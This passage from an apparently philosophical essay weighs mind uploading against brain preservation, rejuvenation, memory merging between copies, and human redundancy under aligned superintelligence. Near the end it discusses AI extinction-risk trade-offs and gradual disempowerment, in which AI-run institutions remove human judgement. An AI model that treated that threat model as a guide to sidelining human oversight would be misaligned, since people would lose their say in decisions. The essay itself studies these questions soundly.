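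The wager also applies to people who might end their lives early so that technicians can reach them in time. A patient with six months left might expect a natural death to ruin the preservation, and hope for 1,400 years of life after revival. If all years count equally, a 0.04% chance of revival is enough to justify giving up the six months. If each doubling of lifespan adds about the same value, the chance must be about 6%. Neither figure accounts for the value of the patient's last months with family, which might be far above the average for half a year.

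### Filling the gaps

Long delays before preservation leave parts of the brain unreadable. A superintelligence could use the surviving tissue, letters and videos, and its general knowledge of brains to infer some of what is missing. It could probably restore general abilities such as speech, but not the memory of a conversation that left no trace outside the lost tissue.

Repairing a ruined patch of cortex also requires guessing which connections to put there, so the repaired patient may have as many invented memories as the upload. The guesswork makes every route less valuable, but it is not a reason to prefer one over another.

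How the superintelligence handles the gaps in memory is partly an ethical choice. If it leaves them empty, the person wakes with amnesia and knows that something is missing. Filling them with plausible memories would make the person feel whole, but they might remember a wedding joke that their brother never made. The more the superintelligence fills in, the more the result resembles the reconstructive uploading that Chalmers describes, and someone who cares about continuity of memory would have to count it as partial survival.

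One advantage of scanning a brain before reviving anyone is that the superintelligence could improve the reconstruction before running it if better records turned up. Running each draft to see how it felt could be wrong, because the draft might be a conscious and badly confused person.

### What the dead agreed to

Nobody can ask a preserved person which of these routes they want, though some left clear instructions. Hayworth has called ASC "cryonics for uploaders", and people who chose it knowing that a fixed brain couldn't restart presumably accept that they would return through a scan. But the Cryonics Institute tells people that future doctors may repair their bodies. Someone who signed up on those terms agreed to an extraordinary medical treatment, which doesn't imply that they agreed to live as software.

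Others may never have agreed to be preserved or revived. Sparks Brain Preservation has separate forms for people who sign up for themselves and for relatives who are having a loved one preserved. If a son signed for his mother, a superintelligence could learn from his signature what he wanted, but very little about whether she wanted to be revived in another century.

For people who left no instructions, a cautious rule would be to preserve their options. Scanning destroys the brain, so if a brain could be repaired, the superintelligence should keep it in storage until repair is ready. If only a scan could bring the person back, re-embodiment seems a better default than uploading, because the person would wake to the kind of life they knew and could then decide whether to upload. Waking them as an upload and asking whether they mind would be less safe, since an unconscious emulation would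 also answer, and its answer wouldn't reveal that it was unconscious.

The superintelligence might also try to predict preserved people's wishes. Their letters and friends could help, but reading those wishes from the brain would require the scan they may not have wanted, and a detailed enough model might already be an unauthorised upload. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also mention privacy, since anyone who can decode a preserved brain can read memories its owner never shared.

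### How long this purpose would last

A superintelligence could finish reviving a few hundred people. Once it had revived everyone who could and should return, nobody would be left to bring back unless more people kept having their brains preserved.

The number of people awaiting revival would depend largely on how many choose preservation before the transition. About 60 million people die each year. If 1% of them chose preservation, 600,000 people would be preserved each year, roughly a thousand times the number in storage now. Preservation matters most to people who might die before rejuvenation becomes available.

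After the transition, accidents would keep adding to the number of people to bring back. If eight billion people each had a 0.07% risk of dying every year, the constant rate Bostrom uses, about 5.6 million would die annually. Most of them would probably be better candidates for repair than today's preserved people, because a rescue team might arrive within minutes and would know how to preserve living tissue. Someone whose brain was crushed or burned would need an earlier scan, and making one may require destroying a healthy brain.

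People who refused rejuvenation could also add to the number of people preserved. Many would refuse because they thought a life should end, and they probably wouldn't want to return. A few might prefer to skip a century or two and see what came next. A capable superintelligence could vitrify them and later rewarm them without uploading them.

The supply might therefore never run out completely, but the part of it that needs uploading would probably shrink as repair improved.

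### Preservation as a reason not to rush AI

In 2026, advocates of preservation gave it another purpose, which applies only before superintelligence arrives. One argument for building superintelligence quickly is that people are dying now of things it could cure. Bostrom's simplest model gives a person 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it goes well. Judged only by expected lifespan, launching it beats never having it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

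1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

People would have less reason to gamble on launching superintelligence if those who died in the meantime could be brought back later. Suppose that preservation gives each person a 25% chance of eventually getting the 1,400 years anyway, by whatever means. Not launching is then worth 40 + 350 = 390 years, and the acceptable risk falls to about 72%. Accepting a risk that high still looks reckless, but the real choice is usually between launching now and launching after more safety work.

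Suppose someone has a 10% chance of dying during a delay, and launching now has a 20% risk of killing everyone. Without preservation, the delay improves that person's chances only if it cuts the risk to below about 11%. If preservation works a quarter of the time, cutting the risk to 13.5% is enough, and if it works nine times in ten, about 19% is enough. A reliable method would therefore make almost any safety gain worth waiting for, while one that works a quarter of the time makes only a modest difference.

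The 25% is also generous. The doctors' 25.5% estimate was only for whether enough information could survive under the right conditions, and a person also needs a timely death, secure storage and a successful revival. Nectome's method requires a planned death, which excludes most people who die suddenly and would raise hard questions about patients with dementia. The leaders of AI companies may also care more about money and power than about avoiding death. Advocates can reply that preservation would still weaken a public argument for haste, whatever the leaders' motives.

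If people agreed to wait on these terms, those who died during the delay would have given up their chance of an earlier cure partly because others told them they might come back. The survivors would owe them a serious attempt at revival, though not necessarily as uploads.

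## Experiences that only a digital mind could have

Rejuvenation and brain repair would return people to a kind of life they already know, but some people might upload because they want a different kind. Engineers could change a running emulation in ways that surgeons can't change a living brain today, which might give the person experiences that no human has had. Assuming again that uploads are conscious, each change is a reason to upload only if virtual reality, an implant or a redesigned biological brain couldn't provide the same experience.

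### Changes that do not need a digital mind

People may not need uploading to gain a new sense, because living brains can already learn to use one. Mice normally see with two colour pigments. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe an experiment in which mice born with the gene for a third pigment developed colour vision like a primate's. When a device on the tongue turns a picture into patterns of touch, adult humans gradually start to experience the tickling as seeing. An implant that sent signals about magnetic fields to the cortex might therefore give a biological person a new sense. Virtual reality couldn't do this, because it works through the senses people already have. For example, it can show ultraviolet light only as a colour they can already see, such as purple.

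Pausing is also possible without uploading. If an operator stopped an emulation and restarted it later, the upload would experience no gap, so it could begin a sentence in March and finish it in June. General anaesthesia already lets people skip a few hours in a similar way, and vitrification might extend this to centuries. Software would be better only for someone who wanted a great many short pauses.

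### Changes that are easier in a digital mind

Doctors already change moods with drugs and electrodes, and stronger methods may come. *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Arena Magazine's review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, describes a future in which people alter their emotions and desires with a thought or a pill. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect large changes of mood to be harder and riskier for biological humans than for digital minds built from scratch, because the humans might need brain surgery and a radical change might destroy their identity. An upload falls between the two, because engineers could change its mood without surgery but a radical change might still destroy its identity.

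Engineers could save an upload before each edit and restore it if the edit went wrong, but the edited person might object. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, imagine a Parkinson's patient who asks in advance that treatment preserve her personality. Electrodes in her brain ease her tremor but make her impulsive, and she likes her new self too much to let doctors reverse the change. An edited upload could likewise refuse to be restored from its saved copy. Uploading also doesn't resolve the worry that engineered happiness is a cheat, which *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten post about *Deep Utopia*, raises about ordinary brains.

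Working memory is the handful of things a person can keep in mind at once. Besides any gain in intelligence, somebody with more of it might hear a whole fugue as a single object. Sotala and Valpola propose an exocortex, an artificial extension that would take part in the brain's thinking the way the two hemispheres take part in each other's. They expect the brain and the exocortex to need months or years to learn what each other's signals mean. An upload would also have to learn this, but could do it at high speed.

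Sharing memories directly would let someone remember their grandmother's wedding as she remembers it. A virtual replay could supply the sights and sounds, but not what they meant to her, given her past. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist who wants to use a physicist's knowledge. Talking helps only when one of them already suspects that some physics is relevant, whereas a mind with both sets of memories could notice the connection unprompted.

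Living brains can share some experiences. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins joined at the head, have a natural bridge between their brains, and Zohny and Savulescu report that each can describe what the other's eyes see. Current technology connects brains far less closely. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people told a third whether to rotate a block in a game like Tetris, and the third person received their decisions through magnetic pulses to the brain. One implant that Sotala and Valpola describe has 96 electrodes, while at least 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain.

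In software, connecting neurons across two emulated brains is no harder than connecting two neurons in the same brain. Translating memories between them is harder, because people's brains are wired differently and a memory copied connection by connection would probably be noise in another brain. A superintelligence that could translate memories between uploads might also do it for biological people with very good implants. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether anyone can copy a person's memories without also copying some of their values.

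### Changes that need a digital mind

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than brains, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. The 2026 LessWrong memo's limit of about five times was for current hardware. An uploaded woman whose virtual surroundings sped up with her would notice the change only when she looked outside them. At a thousand times normal speed, an hour's dinner with a biological friend would last 42 days for her. At a thousandth of normal speed, she could watch a sapling become a forty-year-old tree in what felt like a fortnight.

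Virtual reality could give a biological person part of this. A tennis player could face a virtual ball that moves at a tenth of its usual speed, and time-lapse film already shows trees growing. But neither changes how fast the person lives relative to the real world, and biology allows little room for that. As a rule, cooling by 10 °C halves the speed of chemical reactions. If warming has the opposite effect, a fever of 40 °C would speed up the brain's chemistry by only about 23%. Chalmers thinks people who want to match the speed of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core.

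The gain from running faster might still be modest, because aligned AI can slow down to talk to biological people, and a person with 1,400 years left to live has less need to fit more life into each year. Speed matters most to people who want to live among other fast minds.

Branching means copying a running mind so that both copies carry on. Neither copy would feel the split. Each would remember a single life up to that moment and would know about the other only from being told. Bostrom argues in *Quantity of Experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one, but neither brain would notice the other's experience. A new kind of experience would come later, if the copies merged and one person remembered living both lives.

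Copies could also stay linked. Our brains seem able to follow only one conscious train of thought at a time, which is why people watching a basketball can miss a man in a gorilla suit. Sotala and Valpola suggest that an exocortex or an emulation could run several trains of thought that share one memory without interfering with each other. Somebody could then read a novel and go swimming at the same time, and remember both. Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that some closely related agents could reason perfectly well using only "we", without knowing which member of the group they are.

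Biological people could branch in principle, because re-embodiment could produce two living brains from one stored scan. They could also merge, if technicians scanned both brains, combined the scans and built a third brain from them. But each merge would destroy two healthy brains, so branching for an afternoon and then merging again is realistic only in software.

Linking two living brains would not achieve the same thing as uploading. Sotala and Valpola expect it to resemble a split-brain operation in reverse. Surgeons performing that operation cut the fibres between the hemispheres, and each half then appears to have a mind of its own. Two linked people might become one mind, but removing the link might cut each of them off from whatever the other knew.

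### Merging two copies after a year apart

Suppose Ruth, an upload aged forty, has a father who has refused rejuvenation and is dying. She has also been offered a year on a research ship. She branches into two copies, both in robot bodies. One stays with her father, the other sails, and they agree to merge when the ship returns. A rejuvenated biological Ruth could do most things one after another, but she couldn't postpone her father's last year. An AI could give her false memories of the voyage, but no version of Ruth would have been on the ship.

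The simplest merger would add up what each copy has learned. If a connection between two neurons had strength *w*₀ when Ruth branched, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ in the two copies a year later, then the merged strength is

*w* = *w*₀ + (*w*₁ − *w*₀) + (*w*₂ − *w*₀).

The formula keeps a change that only one copy made to a connection, but if both copies changed it, the formula adds both changes, and the sum may suit neither copy. Suppose each copy changed a random 10% of its connections. Both would then have changed the same 1%, which is trillions of conflicts in a human brain. The real overlap would probably be larger, since both copies would store new memories in the same regions.

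Even changes that don't overlap can clash. Micro Focus' *Merge*, a manual for software that combines programmers' edits, explains that the software can automatically merge edits to different parts of a file but doesn't guarantee that the result makes sense, so programmers test it. Engineers could test a merged Ruth only by running her, which could be as wrong as running rough drafts of a preserved person.

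A gentler method would let one copy live through a recording of the other's year, which would take about nine hours at a thousand times normal speed. The result would probably be more coherent, but the copy who did this would keep her own character and the other's would be lost. Zohny and Savulescu worry that one partner could dominate the other in this way when couples merge.

Whichever method she used, Ruth would have two sets of memories of the same April. She might remember washing her father's face on a morning when she also remembers being at sea in a storm. With labels, she could tell which copy each memory came from, so that she didn't conclude she had abandoned him.

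Events that both copies attended are harder to merge. Suppose both copies of Ruth went to their brother's wedding, where he made a remark about their father. The Post-Self Wiki, a guide to a fictional world in which people merge their copies, distinguishes two kinds of conflict. The copies may have seen an event from different places, in which case their memories fit together, or they may have interpreted it differently. If one Ruth heard a joke and the other an insult, no formula can determine whether the merged Ruth should forgive him, and she would have to think it over again.

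Their beliefs may also have diverged. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge, study the subject further and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. If one Ruth found religion at her father's bedside and the other lost her faith at sea, averaging their beliefs might satisfy neither. Merging could also produce desires that neither copy had.

The two Ruths have also made conflicting promises. The Ruth at home has agreed to marry a neighbour in the spring, and the Ruth on the ship has signed up for a second voyage that leaves the same week. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind is bound by its parts' contracts, but don't answer. Ruth could keep both promises by merging and then branching again, but the neighbour would then marry someone who remembers a year he had no part in, perhaps including another love affair. She would also know any secret a shipmate had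 told the Ruth on the ship in confidence. Copies who plan to merge should probably say so before they make promises or accept secrets.

They should also settle conflicts before they merge, while there are still two people to negotiate. Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, argues that your day self and night self can owe each other justice even though they are continuous with each other. If so, two copies with separate lives and conflicting plans surely can too. So the original Ruth's agreement to merge is some reason to go ahead, but it doesn't settle the matter if a copy now refuses. *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity* (2013), a blog post, imagines copies growing so different that they want a "divorce".

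Whether a copy dies in the merger depends on what survival is. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) attributes to Derek Parfit the view that psychological links are what matters. On that view, each copy loses little by merging after a year apart, because the merged Ruth has 42 years of memories and each copy already had 41 of them. After 400 years apart, she would have 840 years of memories, and each copy would have had only 440 of them. Zohny and Savulescu add that a sudden merger could break enough psychological links to count as a kind of death, while a gradual one might preserve both people.

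Copies of a mind would be easier to merge if they merged often. If each copy changes at a steady rate, the number of conflicts, meaning connections that both have changed, grows roughly with the square of the time apart. Twelve monthly mergers would therefore produce about a twelfth as many conflicts as one merger at the end of the year.

### The argument from a larger space of possible minds

Digital minds may be capable of valuable experiences beyond branching and the other changes people have thought of. In *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a letter to humanity from an imagined future person, Bostrom asks readers to picture a world without music and then to wonder what else they are unable to perceive. The argument is that human minds occupy a small part of the space of possible minds. Evolution shaped them to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible experiences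 all lay in that part. Experiences of great value therefore probably exist outside it, which gives us a reason to explore.

Shulman and Bostrom make a more specific argument about pleasure. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating can add nearly as many. Evolution would therefore have favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. Engineers could design minds that feel pleasures as strong as the worst agonies. This is a good reason to think that stronger pleasures than ours are possible, but the argument is about how our brains evolved, and a redesigned biological brain might allow such pleasures too.

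Some of Shulman and Bostrom's other arguments aren't about new experiences. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they mix up how well one mind can do with how many minds there are. Cheap copying could greatly increase total happiness without giving anyone a new kind of happiness.

The larger space also contains new kinds of misery. Suppose one in a thousand unfamiliar kinds of mind offers something better than any human experience. Someone who tried 3,000 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding one. But if another one in a thousand is a trap that nobody can leave, they would be just as likely to get stuck. The argument therefore supports exploration only if people can come back, which saved copies would make easier for uploads.

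One objection is that we can't value what we can't imagine. Taken strictly, this is too broad, since children can't imagine most of what they will later enjoy as adults. But children can see adults enjoying it, while nobody has become a radically different kind of mind and come back to describe it. Zohny and Savulescu mention a stronger form of the objection, that people may never know enough to choose rationally a procedure that will change their values. Bostrom's letter writer answers that the transformation can be gradual. Each step would then be a small one from a life the person already knows.

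Even if each small step preserved 99% of a person's psychology, 300 steps would leave only about 5%. The person might also undergo value drift, a gradual change in their aims that their earlier self would not have endorsed. So the mind that hears the new music may not be the same person who set out to hear it. The original could stay unchanged and let a copy make the changes, but then only the copy would have the experience. If the copy later merged with the original, Ruth might remember that something had been wonderful but be unable to feel it again.

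The hardest objection to answer is that humans don't need to upload for these experiences to happen. A superintelligence could create new minds designed for them, with no human habits to work around and no earlier identity to protect. If it only matters that the experiences happen, new minds would probably do it better and with fewer resources. Uploading has a purpose here only for people who want to have the experiences themselves. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a moral view that counts benefits to people who already exist but not the creation of happy new ones.

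New minds could still help those people by exploring first and reporting which changes were worth making. Their reports would need careful checking, because a mind designed to love its own experiences would recommend them whether or not a human would be glad to have changed.

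## Becoming superintelligent or being served by a superintelligence

Kurzweil expects uploads to become millions and then billions of times more intelligent than people are now. According to Agar, one of his reasons is that signals travel at about 100 metres per second in a brain and 300 million in a computer. If aligned superintelligence comes first, a machine will already have that kind of intelligence, and people can ask it for what they want. Whether they still have a reason to become superintelligent themselves depends on what they wanted the intelligence for.

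### Results, understanding and participation

Suppose Nadia, a biologist, has worked on malaria for thirty years. She wants the disease to end, and she would also like to understand how the parasite has evaded so many drugs and to help defeat it. An aligned AI can end malaria without her. If she asked it to hold back so that she could contribute, children would die because of the delay.

The AI could also explain the result to her, probably better than any teacher she has had. In a rejuvenated body she would have plenty of time to listen. If the full explanation had a million steps and she took ten seconds to check each one, she would finish in about a year of eight-hour days. But she could check every step and still not see why the whole thing works, because for that she might need to hold hundreds of parts in mind at once. Extra time doesn't help much if her mind can't hold that many. Vinge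 (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Nobody knows how many ideas are too complex for humans to understand. People can understand a lot in layers. For example, a doctor can know that a drug blocks an enzyme without calculating how the electrons move. A superintelligence might therefore be able to explain almost everything Nadia wants to know about malaria, but very little of what it knows about mathematics. She would need a larger mind to understand the rest, because an AI that did the thinking for her wouldn't give her that understanding. Implants might enlarge her mind part of the way.

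Wanting to take part can mean two things. Nadia may want to work something out herself, which requires only a problem of the right difficulty and an AI that doesn't tell her the answer. Or she may want her work to leave the world better off than it would otherwise have been. If the AI would have cured malaria just as soon without her, her work on the cure made no difference, however brilliant it was.

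### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where nobody's effort serves any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the same name, explains that the book separates shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks a society could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy also removes the practical reasons for what people do in their free time. Nobody would need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could condition people's muscles while they slept and an AI could edit knowledge and skills straight into their brains.

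Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) discusses Elon Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. Much of its concern is about power, since it describes a future in which humans can't control the machines. Deep redundancy would remain even if the machines did exactly what people wanted.

Bostrom answers with what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility. The table's examples come from press accounts and reviews of the book, and its last column is a judgement about uploads that Bostrom doesn't make.

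| Source of value | Example | What uploading might add |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | A walk in the woods with the joy of a first child's birth | Stronger pleasures, if living brains can't have them |
| Rich experience | Great art, or the elegance of a finished science | Works too complex for a human mind |
| Activity for its own sake | A cup of tea, a dog to walk | Nothing |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing Everest when a helicopter could take you | Harder challenges |
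| Ties to other people | A gift made by hand for someone you love | Nothing |

Some people will find these answers too easy, because they want their efforts to make a difference. *Book Review* describes Bostrom's suggestion that person A could pledge to be miserable unless person B climbs Everest, which gives B a real reason to climb. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and prefers natural versions, such as a World Cup that a whole country cares about. Some duties also can't pass to a robot, such as remembering a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

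The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from somebody's genes and training exactly how much they would lift in two years, there would be little point in holding the contest. If everyone had a robot body, whoever could afford the best one would win. This problem would be most severe for uploads, because engineers design everything about them. To get a good game, they would have to give up their enhancements and agree on a standard body and probably a standard mind.

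Hammerton sets out a deeper disagreement about what makes a life meaningful. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and people whose efforts are redundant no longer produce any. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that exist. Hammerton criticizes Bostrom for never defending his theory systematically against its rivals or saying how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

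Neither theory gives much support to uploading. If Metz is right, an enhanced upload finds meaning only if it produces value that AI wouldn't have produced anyway. If Bostrom is right, people can find meaning without enhancement, although a larger mind could appreciate more.

### Whether enhancement makes people useful again

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) is an earlier and more cheerful case for enhancement. Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone whose health, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed what any current human could reach without new technology. He imagines the reader at their 170th birthday, having invented new art forms, playing a game more fun than anything in their first hundred years, and belonging to a large organisation that reduces the suffering of wild animals.

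The essay assumes that society offers posthumans opportunities broadly like those it offers people today. *Deep Utopia* drops this assumption. In a solved world, an AI would already be helping the animals better than your organisation could. The volunteering would become another hobby, though the art, the games and the friendships would survive.

The remaining case for enhancement, on which Bostrom and Agar disagree, is that a greater mind is worth having for its own sake. Agar compared large enhancements to a lottery prize of $100 million, which most people don't value a hundred times as much as $1 million. Bostrom thinks money is the wrong comparison. Musically gifted people seem at least as eager to improve as unmusical people, and he guesses that this would hold even in solitary confinement, with nobody to impress. But he admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that the gifted may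 have become good because they already cared more. Even if he is right about the human range, applying his claim to a mind a million times larger is a large extrapolation.

Enhancement does much less for someone who wants to make a difference. Suppose an AI can solve a research problem in an hour. Nadia would take fifty years, or an hour if she were enhanced to match it. Either way, the world gets the answer in an hour. Her contribution is the difference between what happens with her and what would have happened without her, and matching the AI leaves that at zero. To contribute, she would have to overtake every AI that could do the job and stay ahead while engineers improved them.

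A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* objects that people can be useful without being the best at anything. The argument is from comparative advantage, by which even a country that is worse at making everything can usefully specialise and trade. Another reader replies that it would be more productive to give the human's resources to a second superintelligence. In this reader's example, a superintelligence can turn one unit of resources into 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, while a human can turn it into one widget or one gadget. With one unit each, two superintelligences can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, but a human and a superintelligence can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets.

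Uploading makes this problem worse because an upload occupies processors that could run an AI instead. A biological person needs food and a little land, which an AI can use only indirectly. An aligned AI wouldn't take Nadia's processors away for that reason, but her research would be worth less than the work an AI could do on them.

### Whether a brain adds anything to a hybrid

Perhaps people could join with AI instead of competing with it. But the OpenAI employee known as roon, who is on the company's technical staff according to *Read the Roon*, argued in June 2026 that a brain adds nothing to a brain-machine hybrid.

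A simple calculation shows why this could be true of a living brain. Suppose that a fraction *b* of the hybrid's work has to pass through the brain and that the machine does the rest *k* times faster. The hybrid then works

1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*)

times as fast as the brain alone. If the brain does only 1% of the work and the machine is a million times faster, the hybrid is about 100 times as fast as the brain. The machine alone would be 10,000 times as fast as the hybrid. The brain would have to contribute something very valuable to be worth the wait.

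An upload can avoid the delay because the part copied from the brain can run on the same fast hardware as everything else. This is an advantage over implants for anyone who wants to go far beyond human intelligence. But evolution shaped the brain for finding food and mates, and its design is unlikely to be the best one for mathematics, so engineers who cared only about mathematics would eventually remove the copied part.

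Nadia cares about the mathematics, but she also wants to understand it herself, and the part of the hybrid that came from her brain is what makes the understanding hers. Similarly, a parent values a birthday drawing because their daughter made it, even if a printer could have produced a better one. So even if a brain adds nothing to a hybrid's results, it may still be the reason a person wants the hybrid.

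Chess has already been through a small version of this. In 1993 Vinge noted that programs could beat almost all human players, and proposed letting human-computer teams enter tournaments to see whether they could do better. For a while such teams were stronger than computers alone. Programs are now so strong that a player who overrules one usually picks a worse move. Yet people still play, study and watch chess. They use programs to find out which moves were best, but ban computer help during games.

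The chess example shows that people can enjoy an activity long after machines surpass them at it. It is little evidence about activities that served a purpose, because nobody depended on grandmasters for survival. Today's players can also feel useful elsewhere, at work or at home, which they couldn't in a solved world. Chess players kept their game by excluding stronger minds, so they would presumably exclude Nadia too if she returned with an enhanced mind.

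### Keeping the superintelligence off the playing field

Yudkowsky gives his own answer to redundancy in the essay that the two readers were discussing. He compares the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, who live among benevolent superintelligences called Minds, to the four children in the Narnia stories who help a lion called Aslan defeat a witch. Aslan could have defeated her without them. The Minds don't need the humans either, but "the humans need to be needed".

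Yudkowsky wants people to grow into superintelligences themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life. Until they do, he wants superintelligences either to stay out of the area of life where people make their own way, or to share it only with people who are emotionally able to live happily among minds greater than their own. He would also make the first superintelligence unconscious if possible, so that nobody accidentally gives humanity's place as the main character to someone else.

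The first commenter under the essay points out that people would want to grow at different speeds. Whoever grew fastest could make everyone else redundant, just as the AI would have, even if the difference in speed was small. If two people started equal, and one's intelligence doubled every 40 years and the other's every 50, the first would be 32 times as intelligent after a thousand years, on whatever scale measures intelligence. Society could impose a speed limit, but the commenter finds it odd to tell someone to stay less intelligent because the neighbours aren't ready.

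Enhancement also isn't what makes people important again in this plan, because they matter with or without it as long as the superintelligence holds back. If it doesn't hold back, enhancement won't help until people catch up with it, and perhaps not even then.

An aligned AI couldn't avoid intervening in human affairs completely. Yudkowsky treats rescue as a task to finish as fast as possible, so the AI would end malaria at once and leave people the questions that can wait, such as what kind of galaxy to create. He doesn't want them to have token roles that any superintelligence could instantly fill better. But people's decisions matter only if their mistakes do too. *Deep Utopia* briefly mentions zones where nobody would rescue a climber who fell. *Book Review* asks what should happen when the dying climber changes his mind and shouts for help. The AI would have to decide how bad things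 could get before it stepped in, and the sooner it stepped in, the less people's own efforts would count.

### Enlarging an upload step by step

Vinge thought it would be easier to reach superhuman intelligence by amplifying human minds than by building AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. That reason no longer applies if AI gets there first, but his hope that humans might become their own successors doesn't depend on the order. He worried that evolution had taught us to see competition as deadly, and thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He never claimed that amplified humans would be safer.

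He also had a reason for minds to grow that matters more the longer people live. After a few thousand years, a mind that stayed the same size would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". This would hardly affect someone with 1,400 years ahead, but it could spoil most of the million years a backed-up mind might expect. Bostrom worries less about repetition. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, he says the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century before. The need for enhancement therefore depends on what someone lives for, since discoveries would require it and pleasures like tea would not.

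Suppose Nadia uploads and decides to enhance her mind. The easiest change is to think faster. She would have the same thoughts but more of them per hour, which would change her character very little, though her biological friends would seem almost motionless. Agar worries that thoughts above a certain speed may not be conscious, because the brain's fastest work, such as predicting where a tennis ball will land, is unconscious. But that work is fast relative to the brain's conscious thoughts. Speeding up everything in an upload equally would keep their relative speeds the same, so the example is weak evidence for a speed limit on conscious thought.

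More memory is a slightly larger change. Nadia would never again forget a colleague's name, but she would also remember every humiliation as vividly as on the day it happened. Bostrom notes that it isn't obvious how much forgetting is good for us. Some of what we call a forgiving nature may come from forgetting the offense.

If Nadia could hold fifty ideas in mind at once instead of a handful, she could understand the explanation she couldn't follow before. She would also stop needing the sketches and rough analogies she used to think with, and these might have been a large part of what her friends recognised as her.

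After that, engineers could add faculties no human has had, such as a feel for how proteins fold, without deleting anything. But if each round of additions doubled the size of her mind, then after ten rounds the part copied from her brain would be less than a thousandth of the whole. The additions might produce all the answers while the copied part only observed. roon's argument would then apply inside her own mind. If removing the original Nadia wouldn't change any answer, it's doubtful that she is the one who understands.

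Engineers could reduce this risk by training the new parts through the old ones, so that they developed from her memories and interests. This would take longer than adding ready-made parts.

Bostrom lists conditions under which he thinks somebody would most clearly remain the same person:

- The changes add to old abilities without removing any, and she can still use the old ones from time to time.
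- They come gradually, and she chooses each step freely and competently.
- She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships.
- The change fits the story she tells about her life.

Nadia's ten doublings could satisfy every condition on this list and still leave the original part of her mind with nothing to do. She would need to add the condition that her old cares and memories still shape what the whole mind does.

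### Whether the person would still care

Agar thinks enhancement may threaten those cares, because much of what we want may depend on how intelligent we are now. A radically enhanced mother could protect her children far better than before, but she might no longer want to. Agar suspects most parents would find losing the desire to protect their children as chilling as losing the ability.

Bostrom's best reply compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has far greater mental powers than an infant, wants different things and remembers almost nothing of infancy. If that much change destroys a person in the sense that matters, then so does growing up, yet nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. If it doesn't, someone could become posthuman through a change no more profound and remain the same person. Bostrom adds that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would pity anyone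 who failed to.

The comparison is a better reply to the general fear of change than to Agar's example of the parent. A seven-year-old who stops caring about dinosaurs hasn't let anybody down, but adults have made promises, and other people have arranged their lives around them. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad overall for an imaginary husband, Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to a wife who strongly wants him to stay human. He treats Mr Bloggs as a special case because most people could keep their commitments even better with greater abilities. But Agar's parent has lost the wish to keep hers, and greater abilities can't restore it.

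We also judge growing up after we have done it. Adults are glad they grew up, but an enhanced mother who had stopped loving her children might also be glad of the change. Her approval would show only that she liked her new values.

Agar says only that he suspects such a loss would happen. Among humans, more intelligent parents don't seem to love their children less, and nothing about a better memory or wider attention obviously weakens affection. Nobody has any evidence about minds a million times as intelligent as ours. Vinge wonders what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the soul it once was, though he also says it would be everything the original was and vastly more.

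An upload has some protection here that a child doesn't. Nadia could write down what she is unwilling to lose and ask an aligned AI to predict the effect of each step. She could stop at the first sign that her daughter bored her. She could also wait until her daughter was grown. At Bostrom's yearly death risk of 0.07%, she would have about a 1.4% chance of dying during twenty years of waiting in a rejuvenated body, which many parents would accept.

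## Whether uploading would preserve human influence

People who don't want to become superintelligent may still want a say in how AI runs the world. An aligned AI could keep them healthy and rich without giving them a say. Some advocates of uploading think it would keep humans in charge, because uploads could think as fast as the AI systems making the decisions.

### How people could lose influence to helpful AI

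Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any AI rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because they need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated, and it loses that reason if AI does the work better and more cheaply. States funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with robots might remove that check on his power.

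Decisions could also become too fast for people to follow. If AI systems negotiated at 1,000 times human pace, one week would contain about 19 years of their deliberation, and a sixty-day public consultation would last them 164 years. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will remove it. People then get worse at making decisions for lack of practice, which makes it easier to justify excluding them from later decisions.

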